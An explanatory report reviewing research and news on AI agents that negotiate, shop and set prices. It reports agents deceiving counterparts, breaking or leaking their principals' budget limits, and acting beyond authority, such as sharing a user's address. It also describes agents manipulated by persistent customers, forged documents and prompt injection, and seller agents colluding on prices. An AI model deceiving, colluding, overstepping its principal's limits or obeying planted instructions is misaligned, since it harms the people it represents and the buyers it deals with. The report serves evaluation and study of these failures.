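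To test whether the messages mattered, Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed them and let agents exchange only offers. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared, so it had depended on what the buyer wrote. The trained seller kept a price advantage, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%, which leaves few deals to judge by. For buyers, this is fairly good evidence that training taught the model to profit from misleading language. A developer who trains an agent only on profit may get better prices but a less honest agent, although the test covered only one small model.

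Lying more can backfire. In longer bidding contests in *Evolving Deception*, the strongest models that didn't reason before answering won 80% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception, but only 66% when the instructions allowed it. Their deception density was 0.36 in the first case and 0.62 in the second. Because the models lied in both cases, the comparison doesn't show how an honest bidder would have done.

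Results from Vending-Bench don't clearly show whether deception increases an agent's earnings. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2, and its false claims to suppliers clearly saved it some money. Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest than its predecessor and earned less. Honesty may have reduced its earnings, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* offers another explanation. At its highest setting, the model produced about five times as much reasoning text, so it filled its memory more often and had to summarise what it knew. At a lower setting it did much better, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

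Among the three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, although both deceived suppliers. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked twelfth after haggling weakly and placing orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, which shows that other habits can cost an agent more money than honesty does.

No study here compares the same capable agent with and without a strict rule against false statements, over a relationship long enough for the other side to discover lies. The evidence so far suggests that an honest agent gives up little in one-off deals with untrained models, and perhaps considerably more against agents trained for profit.

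### Persuading people

An agent can also change what a person wants to pay without saying anything false. The best recent evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and compared AI systems with laypeople, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The researchers registered their plans in advance and gave the human persuaders strong incentives to do well. The AI systems were more persuasive than the champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations.

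The donations are the result most relevant to bargaining because they cost people money, whereas changing an opinion in a survey is free and easily reversed. But a donor doesn't have to agree on a price with the canvasser or wonder whether another charity would accept less, while a buyer can make a counter-offer, compare other sellers or leave, and knows that every extra dollar goes to the other side.

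Persuasion could affect a negotiation by raising the buyer's reservation price, the most they are willing to pay. Suppose a bicycle is worth $70 to the buyer, the seller's minimum is $40, and they split the apparent surplus equally, so the price is $55. If an AI seller convinces the buyer that the bicycle is worth $80, the price rises to $60, and the buyer's real gain falls from $15 to $10. If it convinces the buyer that the bicycle is worth $110, the price is $75, and the buyer loses $5 while believing they gained $35. It is unknown whether AI sellers can change buyers' valuations this much, and a donation experiment doesn't measure it.

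Results from politics also depend on how much there is to say about the topic. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with factual claims, but the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. An agent can cite many facts about immigration or taxes but far fewer about a used bicycle, and the buyer can inspect the brakes. Citing many facts might work better for selling insurance or a complicated phone contract, where a customer can't easily check what the agent says.

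The best controlled evidence on AI sellers comes from an older study, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from chatbots or human workers. When customers didn't know they were talking to software, the chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbots identified themselves at the start, purchases fell by about 80%. The chatbots followed a structured script and didn't bargain, and people are now much more used to talking to AI. Still, the experiment shows that a persuasive message can fail once customers know it comes from software.

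The negotiations between GPT-5 and business students in *PieArena* are closer to real bargaining, and the agent took about 60% of the surplus when they negotiated only over price. But the results don't show whether its arguments persuaded the students or it just made less generous offers. An experimenter could separate the two by giving every buyer the same sequence of offers and adding persuasive messages for only half the buyers. Miceli-Barone and colleagues removed the messages from negotiations between models and found that GPT-5.2's results depended mostly on its offers, though people may respond to messages quite differently.

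## How do agents fail the people they represent?

Agents can directly harm the people they represent, for example by overspending. In a simulated sale that Stanford HAI describes, a buyer had $500 to spend on an iPhone with a retail price of $1,000. The buyer's agent paid $900, which was below retail but $400 over budget.

### Breaking the budget

The iPhone sale comes from *The Automated but Risky Game* by Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025). The researchers collected retail prices for 100 real products, including electronics, cars and real estate, and asked GPT-4o to estimate each one's wholesale price. They used 50 of them in the main experiment. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale price. The researchers instructed the seller not to go below the wholesale price and the buyer not to exceed its budget.

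Nine models each played buyer and seller against all nine, including themselves, at five budget levels, negotiating over products such as a Toyota Camry. This produced 20,250 negotiations (9 × 9 × 50 × 5) of up to 30 rounds each.

| Budget level | Rule | Budget for the Camry |
|---|---|---|
| High | 120% of retail | $32,394 |
| Retail | The retail price | $26,995 |
| Middle | Halfway between retail and wholesale | $24,296 |
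| Wholesale | The wholesale price | $21,596 |
| Low | 80% of wholesale | $17,277 |

When the buyer's budget is below the seller's minimum price, any sale breaks at least one side's limit. A language model receives its limit as one sentence among many, and nothing in the model forces its next message to stay within that limit. After a long exchange about discounts, it may agree to a price outside its limit because such conversations usually end in agreement.

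The table shows how often each model broke its limit, as a share of all its negotiations in that role.

| Model | As buyer, paid over budget | As seller, sold below wholesale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
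| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

These averages understate the risk for people with little to spend. Buyers overspent only when their budget was below the retail price. At the three budgets below it, Qwen2.5-7B overspent about 20% of the time and o3 about 5%. Most sellers also sold at a loss most often when the buyer had the low budget.

Some buyers paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had the high budget. Typically, the seller asked early on how much the buyer could spend, the buyer's agent answered, and the seller then raised its price towards that figure. Four of the models overpaid to some degree, while the DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 did not. Zhu and colleagues say they told buyers not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but the full instructions in their appendix don't include that line, so the buyers may not have broken any instructions.

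Other buyers kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum, until the 30 rounds ran out. This was most common among weak models with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B. A stalled negotiation wastes time and computing power, but it does the principal less harm than a bad purchase.

The models also got very different prices. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. When GPT-3.5 was selling, the best buyer's average discount was only 2.6 percentage points larger than the worst buyer's, but when GPT-3.5 was buying, the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points.

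When DeepSeek-R1 represented both sides, the average discount across products was 6.11%, which would put the Camry at $25,346. When GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1, the average discount was 17.35%, which would put it at $22,311. A dealer with the weaker agent would therefore give up about $3,034 on one car, and its margin over the wholesale price would fall by 81%, from $3,750 to $715. The 14.13% drop in earnings reported for the weakest seller is the drop in the price paid, so its profit probably fell by much more.

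All nine models in the study are now old, and the wholesale prices are only estimates. GPT-4o judged whether a buyer had accepted an offer, so some of the rarer breaches could be its misreadings.

### Talked into giving away the stock

A budget is a number, so ordinary software can check a price against it. It is harder to specify how an agent should respond when a customer keeps asking for a favour.

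In spring 2025, *Project Vend*, a partnership between Anthropic and Andon Labs, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

Customers talked Claudius into offering discount codes, lowering prices it had already quoted, and giving away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. It sold other metal cubes for less than they cost because it quoted prices without doing any research. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also missed easy profits.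 When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it said it would keep the request in mind.

Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. In an ordinary chat, the model serves the person making the request, but in a shop it serves the owner while talking only to the customer. If it treats the customer as its user, it may give discounts to be helpful, at the owner's expense.

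Persistence makes this worse, because a customer has to succeed only once. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of giving in to any one message, regardless of what came before. Over 140 messages, the chance that it gives in at least once is

1 − 0.98^140, or about 94%

In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* let the AI agent Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. According to Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, the agent kept to its rules while only a handful of colleagues could write to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. One of them sent more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. After another journalist cited an invented company rule, Claudius cut every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and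 ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

Anthropic then installed a version based on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its chief executive. At first this version refused requests for lower prices. Then the journalist who had invoked the Soviet Union produced a forged company document and fake minutes showing that the board had suspended sales for profit. Both agents accepted the documents, and everything was free again.

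Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long conversation history may have made it harder for the agent to keep track of its goals. Anthropic also said that this model had fewer guardrails than the models it offers to customers. An agent with a perfect memory would still have needed a way to check who was on the board.

A December follow-up to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the newer version of the agent did better in Anthropic's own offices, where loss-making weeks became rare. The agent could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. It also had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes.

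The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it shared many of the same weaknesses. Part of the improvement may have come about because the customers, who were Anthropic's staff, had begun to tire of asking for deals.

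Neither trial measured what share of requests Claudius gave in to. The trials show what determined people can get from such an agent, but ordinary customers might not try nearly as hard.

### Obeying a limit but revealing it

A model that never exceeds its limit can still reveal that limit to the counterpart. It receives the limit in the same text as everything else it uses to write messages, and has no separate place to store confidential information. The limit is also a natural reason to give when refusing an offer.

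*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 1,435 short negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. Each agent faced a scripted counterpart and could ask a simulated client for approval. In one case, an internet provider offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but revealed its client's minimum by adding that she would file a complaint unless she got at least $145. The provider paid $145.

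Liu counted a negotiation as a "faithful success" if the agent reached the correct outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret. When no acceptable deal existed, the correct outcome was to walk away. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Faithful success | Revealed the limit | Broke the limit | Followed a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 75% | 2% | 1% | 25% |
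| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 33% | 5% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 18% | 3% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 40% | 4% | 57% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B | 6% | 80% | 3% | 40% |

Sixteen of the 17 models revealed the limit more often than they broke it. Across all models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that any particular deal served the principal.

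If an agent leaks its principal's limit, the principal can lose the whole gain, because the counterpart can hold out for exactly that price. Liu measured this on a scale where 0 is a deal at the limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get. A simple program that kept the limit secret averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the limit, the average fell to 0.

That result follows from the script, in which the counterpart offers exactly the limit once it has that information. Real counterparts may take less advantage of it. In the experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, agents that had the other side's limit often failed to exploit it. Liu's figure is therefore a worst case when the counterpart is a language model, but a professional salesperson would probably exploit the limit.

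Counterparts can also try to extract secrets. Asking for a fact under a pretext, such as an unnecessary security check, worked in 2% to 56% of attempts, depending on the model. Prompt injection, which means planting an instruction in a message, worked in 5% to 57%. Injection raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 16 percentage points, while false deadlines and invented rules made almost no difference. Invented rules had worked well in the newsroom, but the journalists there had hours, while Liu's negotiations lasted ten turns at most.

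An agent can do as much harm by hinting at private information as by stating it. *MAGPIE* (2025), a benchmark in which agents negotiate while holding private information, counts a hint that could hurt the agent as a partial leak. If a buyer's limit is $70, an agent that calls an offer of $72 "just a little too high" reveals almost as much as one that states the limit. The benchmark tests both agents that know which facts are private and agents that have to work this out from their role. In practice, agents often have to work it out, because few people think to list everything they want kept private.

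### What the principal never said

Suppose a woman tells her agent to buy a bicycle for up to $70. She hasn't mentioned that she needs it by Friday, or that she can't carry a heavy frame upstairs. Without other information, the agent will fill these gaps by assuming whatever seems typical. If it pays $45 for a heavy bicycle that arrives a week late, it would still get an excellent score on a test that measures only price.

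Even the $70 could mean either the most she can afford or roughly what she expects to pay. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers with generous budgets tended to accept a price as soon as it fell within the budget, although they had instructions to get the lowest possible price. The average discount varied by nearly 9 percentage points between budget levels. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because a buyer with a budget of $21,596 needs 20% off the Camry to stay within it. But people who state a high budget just to be safe may end up paying more.

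A principal's wishes can also change during a negotiation. In 30% of Liu's situations, the simulated principal tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements that agents reached afterwards, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. In 2% to 23% of negotiations, depending on the model, agents accepted a deal or shared a protected document without the approval they needed, although they could have asked for it in a single turn.

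No one knows how often agents misread people in real purchases, because researchers usually assign the preferences. Longer interviews might help, since agents in Project Swap learned only a little about people's taste in books from a five-minute chat.

### Handing over the inbox

An agent that knows more about its principal can represent them better, but it can also reveal more. NPR reports that Muse, Meta's personal agent, could spot a price drop for the retired man in Houston only because he had given it access to his inbox. Users can also connect their bank accounts and calendars. The man connected his credit card but refused to link his bank account, and he kept his bank's emails in a separate email account.

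Another user told NPR that his agent gave his home address to a buyer on Facebook Marketplace without his permission. Meta says Muse is highly secure and each agent runs on its own cloud computer, which other agents can't access. This isolation protects stored data from other agents, but doesn't stop an agent from including an address in a message. In Liu's tests, models disclosed sensitive facts, such as identity numbers, in 3% to 33% of negotiations.

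### When the provider also earns from the seller

The company that supplies an agent may have its own reasons to want a particular deal. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* distinguishes between agents that "work for you" and agents that "work on you".

A commission can put the interests of an agent's provider in conflict with those of its user. Suppose the provider of a buyer's agent receives 5% of the sale price from the seller. If the agent buys a bicycle for $60 instead of $50, the provider earns 50 cents more and the buyer loses $10. If the agent walks away, the provider earns nothing. A provider that trained its agent to increase its own revenue would get one that overpays and closes too many deals, even if nobody had told it to favour sellers.

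Experiments suggest that models will recommend sponsored products against the user's interests. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) recounts a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, when nudged, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. In the paper's own tests on twelve models, a short request from the user for a comparison table removed the preference for sponsored products, except when the products were harmful in themselves, since comparing prices doesn't make those safer.

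These studies concern recommendations, and there is no comparable measurement for agents that bargain. A biased negotiator would be harder to catch than a biased recommender. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), a proposal for placing advertisements in chatbot answers, says that platforms must mark the advertisements clearly. But a platform can't mark a $10 concession that a buyer's agent makes too early, and the buyer can't ask for a table of the deals the agent might have reached. The same proposal defines "social welfare" as the combined benefit to advertisers and the platform, so a system built to maximise it gives no direct weight to what the user gains or loses.

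### Do newer models and better scaffolds help?

Developers have since replaced many of the models behind these failures. In TERMS-Bench, for example, models almost never closed a deal when no bargaining zone existed. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger negotiators had fewer failures overall (a correlation of −0.67), though they compared only six models. Project Vend improved with a newer model and better tools. In September 2026, Anthropic released *Building Commerce Agents with Claude*, a blueprint that gives developers ready-made scaffolds and guardrails for shopping agents. It is a product announcement and doesn't show how well the guardrails work.

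Simple fixes helped less than expected in Liu's tests on one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Adding a checklist of an agent's duties to the instructions made no clear difference. A software check on binding actions stopped nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it didn't check messages, so the model revealed as many secrets as before. A third approach, adapted from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, reduced breaches but cut the agreement rate from 59% to 26%. Faithful success fell by 7 percentage points because the agent missed many deals that its principal would have wanted.

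Liu didn't test the leading commercial models and turned off or limited reasoning in the tested models that supported it, so the best current agents may do considerably better. A hand-written program achieved faithful success in 92% of the same negotiations, compared with 75% for the best language model tested. The program had an advantage because its author knew how the test worked, but the result shows that most of the tasks were solvable.

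More capable models still make some of these mistakes. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) includes a negotiation between two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that each had information showing that a profitable price existed. A safeguard had to block their trade, and both earned nothing. In another negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller turned down a final price that would have earned it 3.6 and ended with zero. These are hand-picked illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are.

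Memory also remains a problem for agents that work for months. Andon Labs has an agent called Luna running a shop in San Francisco. The shop was losing money quickly in September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), though memory may not be the reason. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first needed a reminder of a policy it had written itself. An agent that forgets its own rules can't reliably enforce its principal's limits either.

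## What happens when many agents bargain in one market?

One agent buying one bicycle does not change the market. But if every buyer and seller uses an agent, sellers get far more enquiries, prices react to each other faster, and a habit the agents share can affect thousands of deals at once.

### Cheaper deals, and more of them

Economists have made the optimistic case. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, builds on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that the cost of using markets shapes how people organise business. People have to find out prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Agents could do most of this work at very low cost.

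Suppose a seller who would take $40 advertises a bicycle at $80, and a buyer would pay up to $70. They could agree on $55, for a gain of $15 each. But if haggling takes up $20 worth of each person's time, neither will bother. If each used an agent that could haggle for them at a cost of 50 cents, the sale would happen and they would keep $29 of the $30 combined gain.

Agents can also hold many negotiations at once and start them early. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a rental in the summer of 2027. In Rubinstein's bargaining model, patience is an advantage only over a less patient counterpart, so it should matter less once both sides use agents. Patience also doesn't help a buyer who needs the item within days.

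When agents make messages easy to send, the people who receive them can get too many to handle, a problem economists call congestion. Suppose 100 people want to buy bicycles and 100 want to sell one. If each buyer writes to three sellers, a seller gets three enquiries on average. If every buyer's agent writes to every seller, each seller gets 100 enquiries, and at most one can lead to a sale. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of the job market, where AI-written applications can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. They expect platforms to respond with small charges, much as the internet company Cloudflare now lets websites charge AI agents for visits.

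The effect on prices is harder to predict. The internet largely didn't make sellers of the same product charge the same price, though many economists expected it to. Agents could even widen the differences. If an agent finds a buyer exactly the right bicycle, the buyer has less reason to switch to a cheaper one, so the seller can charge more. Sellers may also make prices harder to compare, or use what agents reveal about the buyers they represent to set a price for each buyer.

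Sellers can already charge shoppers different prices without using agents. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Manchon and two co-authors, 2026) describes a study in which 437 volunteers ordered the same groceries through the delivery service Instacart. At one Washington supermarket, a dozen eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79 depending on the shopper. Instacart said the prices were randomised and used no personal data, and it soon ended its price tests. Agents could expose such differences by comparing the prices they were charged, but only if their principals let them share that information.

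### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

Shahidi and colleagues offer theory and evidence from related markets. Bansal, Hua and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market and tested agents in it (*Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). Assistant agents represented customers who wanted a meal or a contractor, and service agents represented the businesses. The agents could search, exchange messages, make formal offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

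A customer's gain was

value × fit − price

where fit is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the value at twice the average price of the requested items. If a plate of flautas costs $11 on average, a customer who also wants live music values the right meal at $22. Buying it for $10 at a restaurant with music is a gain of $12, while buying it at one without music is a loss of $10.

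When the assistant agents had to write their own search queries, the leading models did better than a program that simply picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches instead, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the largest possible gain. This supports the optimistic case, since the agents learned by talking what the listings didn't show.

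In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may usually perform better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but that didn't improve its results.

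One likely reason is that agents tended to take the first acceptable offer. In a test with three offers, they chose the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was smaller in some cases. When hiring a contractor, for example, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. By contrast, the leading models showed almost no preference for businesses at the top of the search results.

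In the test of search position, the three businesses were identical. If they were also identical in the test of reply order, taking the first offer cost the customer nothing. But when offers differ, a customer who takes the first one can overpay, because a business that instantly offers $70 would beat one that replies a minute later with $50. Businesses would then have more reason to speed up their replies than to lower their prices. A marketplace could reduce the problem by holding offers for a few minutes and delivering them together.

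The researchers also let businesses put prompt injections and false claims in their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews, and warnings about food poisoning at competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although a strongly worded injection sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest business.

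All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Reputations also did not carry over from one purchase to the next in this market, so a restaurant that lied about an award kept its customers, whereas a real one might lose them after the first meal. The tests mostly measured which business an agent chose, not how well it haggled.

### Eight sellers and a private channel

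Buyers benefit from agents partly because sellers compete for them. That benefit disappears if the sellers' agents stop competing.

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the competitive level by not undercutting each other. In explicit collusion, they agree to do this, for instance by exchanging messages. In tacit collusion, each seller watches its rivals' prices and keeps its own high because it expects them to respond to any cut. Competition law traditionally treats only explicit collusion as illegal, and *OECD workshop addresses algorithms collusion issues* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2017) warned that algorithms widen the grey area between the two.

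In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* reported a pricing experiment with three to eight AI agents as sellers. All paid the same wholesale price, and each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed the private channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

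The first result is clear evidence of explicit collusion. The second is weaker evidence, because identical prices can also result from fierce competition between sellers with the same costs and the same product. Collusion would push the price further above cost, but Anthropic doesn't report that gap.

An instruction to maximise profit can lead to either kind of collusion. Suppose several sellers pay $10 for an item, and buyers will pay up to $20 and always choose the cheapest seller. Buyers want 120 items a week, so at $20 the sellers share a profit of $1,200. With three sellers, each earns $400. One that cuts its price to $19.99 earns almost $1,200 that week, but nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at cost. The cut therefore brings forward three weeks of profit and gives up all the later ones. If each seller values next week's profit at δ times this week's, n sellers can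 sustain the high price when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

That is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. A patient agent that cares only about profit has no reason to prefer competition. It can propose a common price if it is able to send messages, or otherwise match the other sellers' prices and never be the first to cut.

A real agreement can still break down because each seller gains by cheating on it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports that on Vending-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its competitors and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". GPT-5.6 Sol, also on Vending-Bench, later broke its own agreement on the price of water.

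### How robust is tacit collusion?

Better evidence on tacit collusion comes from experiments that compare prices with a calculated competitive level. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate and were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

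The wording of the instructions affected the agents' prices and profits. When the instructions included a second reminder about profit, the agents earned almost as much as a monopolist would. When a statement that lower prices usually increase sales took the place of that reminder, the agents charged less, though still more than the competitive price. To find out why, the researchers went back to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so avoiding a price war was at least part of the reason for the high prices. Fish and colleagues later found similar results with GPT-5.2.

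However, two copies of one model are an easy case for collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number and type of sellers, using a small open model from DeepSeek.

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two, both patient | 22% |
| Three, all patient | 36% |
| Four, all patient | 11% |
| Five, all patient | 3% |
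| Two, one interested only in immediate profit | 10% |
| Two, only one able to see the other's past prices | 7% |
| Two, one larger and one smaller model | 21% |

With GPT-5-mini, the two patient sellers charged 57% more than the competitive price. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when one seller was impatient and 42% above it when only one could see the other's prices, so differences between sellers may protect buyers less as models improve. An instruction to avoid collusion worked, and pushed the two patient sellers' prices 29% below the competitive level. But sellers have little reason to add an instruction that reduces their profit so much.

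Using models from different companies doesn't reliably help either. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four sellers in a market and measured what share of a monopoly's extra profit they captured. Four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79%, four copies of a small Gemini model 72%, and four copies of a DeepSeek model 24%. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, but only because they priced above the monopoly level and lost customers. Mixed markets were no less collusive on average. A market with one seller of each type was less collusive, but markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive, because Gemini opened with high prices that others followed. Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less.

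The software around the model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and set one price per round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing every 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when they faced each other.

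In all of these experiments, sellers posted prices and didn't haggle. Private haggling could make tacit collusion harder, because a seller can give one buyer a discount without its competitors noticing. Keppo and colleagues' result for sellers with unequal information is consistent with this. But private haggling would not prevent explicit collusion if the sellers' agents can write to each other, as Anthropic's could.

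### When knowing more prevents a deal

Hiding prices can protect buyers from collusion, but Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that buyers and sellers can fail to reach a deal when their limits are hidden. *Who Should Know What?* used ten recent models to test whether agents should therefore tell each other everything.

In one game, two agents exchanged two kinds of goods. In another, an auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time. The program paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and completed a sale if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Under partial disclosure, agents in the exchange game knew which good the other side preferred, and agents in the auction knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. Under full disclosure, they knew the exact values and costs. The table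 shows the share of the largest possible gain that the agents achieved when they all ran on the same model.

| Game | Model | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Exchange | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Exchange | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Exchange | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
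| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

In the auction, the agents' prices still matched the right buyers and sellers, but both sides asked for too much. Suppose a seller's cost is $40 and a buyer's value is $70. If each knows only their own limit, the seller might ask $50 and the buyer bid $60, and they trade at $55. If each also knows the other's limit, the seller may ask $68 because the buyer can afford it, and the buyer may bid $42 because the seller would still profit. The bid is below the asking price, so the sale fails and they lose the $30 gain they could have shared. With full information, both agents know that a deal is possible but not which price to choose, and in this auction they could not try again.

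When agents could talk, full disclosure more often changed who gained. GPT-6 Sol used its knowledge to propose exchanges that were better for itself but smaller in total. In markets that gave the second agent more room to do this, that agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. In another game, over a single price, full disclosure raised Grok 4.7's agreement rate from 80% to 100%, but its deals became much more lopsided. On a scale where an equal split scores 1 and a 95–5 split scores 0.19, their score fell from 0.89 to 0.17.

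Exact information was more useful when the deal was complicated. With ten goods to trade instead of two, nine of the ten models achieved larger gains under full disclosure than under partial disclosure. A mediator with full information that proposed a deal for both sides also came close to the best possible result. This suggests that a marketplace could collect exact limits without showing them to the negotiating agents, though both principals would have to trust the marketplace. The games were small and the values were known, so the percentages would not carry over directly to a real market.

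### Would unequal agents widen inequality?

In Anthropic's employee market, stronger agents got better prices from weaker ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites this and similar results as early evidence that people with more resources could come to dominate others through their agents. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish three sources of advantage: whether someone has an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run.

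Unequal agents widen inequality only if richer people have the better agents and keep that advantage. The weaker side must also lack an easy alternative, such as another seller with a fair posted price, and people must bargain over enough of their spending for the difference to matter.

Richer people could gain more even if everyone can buy the same agent at the same price. Suppose a premium agent costs $200 a year and saves 2% more than a free one, about the gap that Stanford HAI reported in simulated retail negotiations. It pays for itself only if the buyer negotiates more than $10,000 of purchases a year. A household that negotiates $50,000 gains $800 after the fee, while one that negotiates $5,000 is better off with the free agent, even though it then pays slightly more for what it negotiates.

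One reply is that good agents will become cheap. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) reports that better models are becoming available at lower prices, and that the number of developers offering the best performance at some price rose from two to eight in three years. Shahidi and colleagues add that software costs almost nothing to copy, so the best agent isn't scarce in the way that the best lawyer is. But they also note that if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. They expect the benefit of extra computing power to shrink eventually, and say that agents may then be free to use and funded by advertising. Such an agent might not act in its user's interest.

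Cheap agents alone don't put both sides on equal terms, because the result of haggling over price depends on how good an agent is relative to its counterpart. If every agent improves equally, the weaker side still loses. In TERMS-Bench, large gaps remained even among models that closed nearly every possible deal. The widest gap may be between consumers and companies, because a company that sells the same contract thousands of times can test its agent on every variation, while a customer signs it only once.

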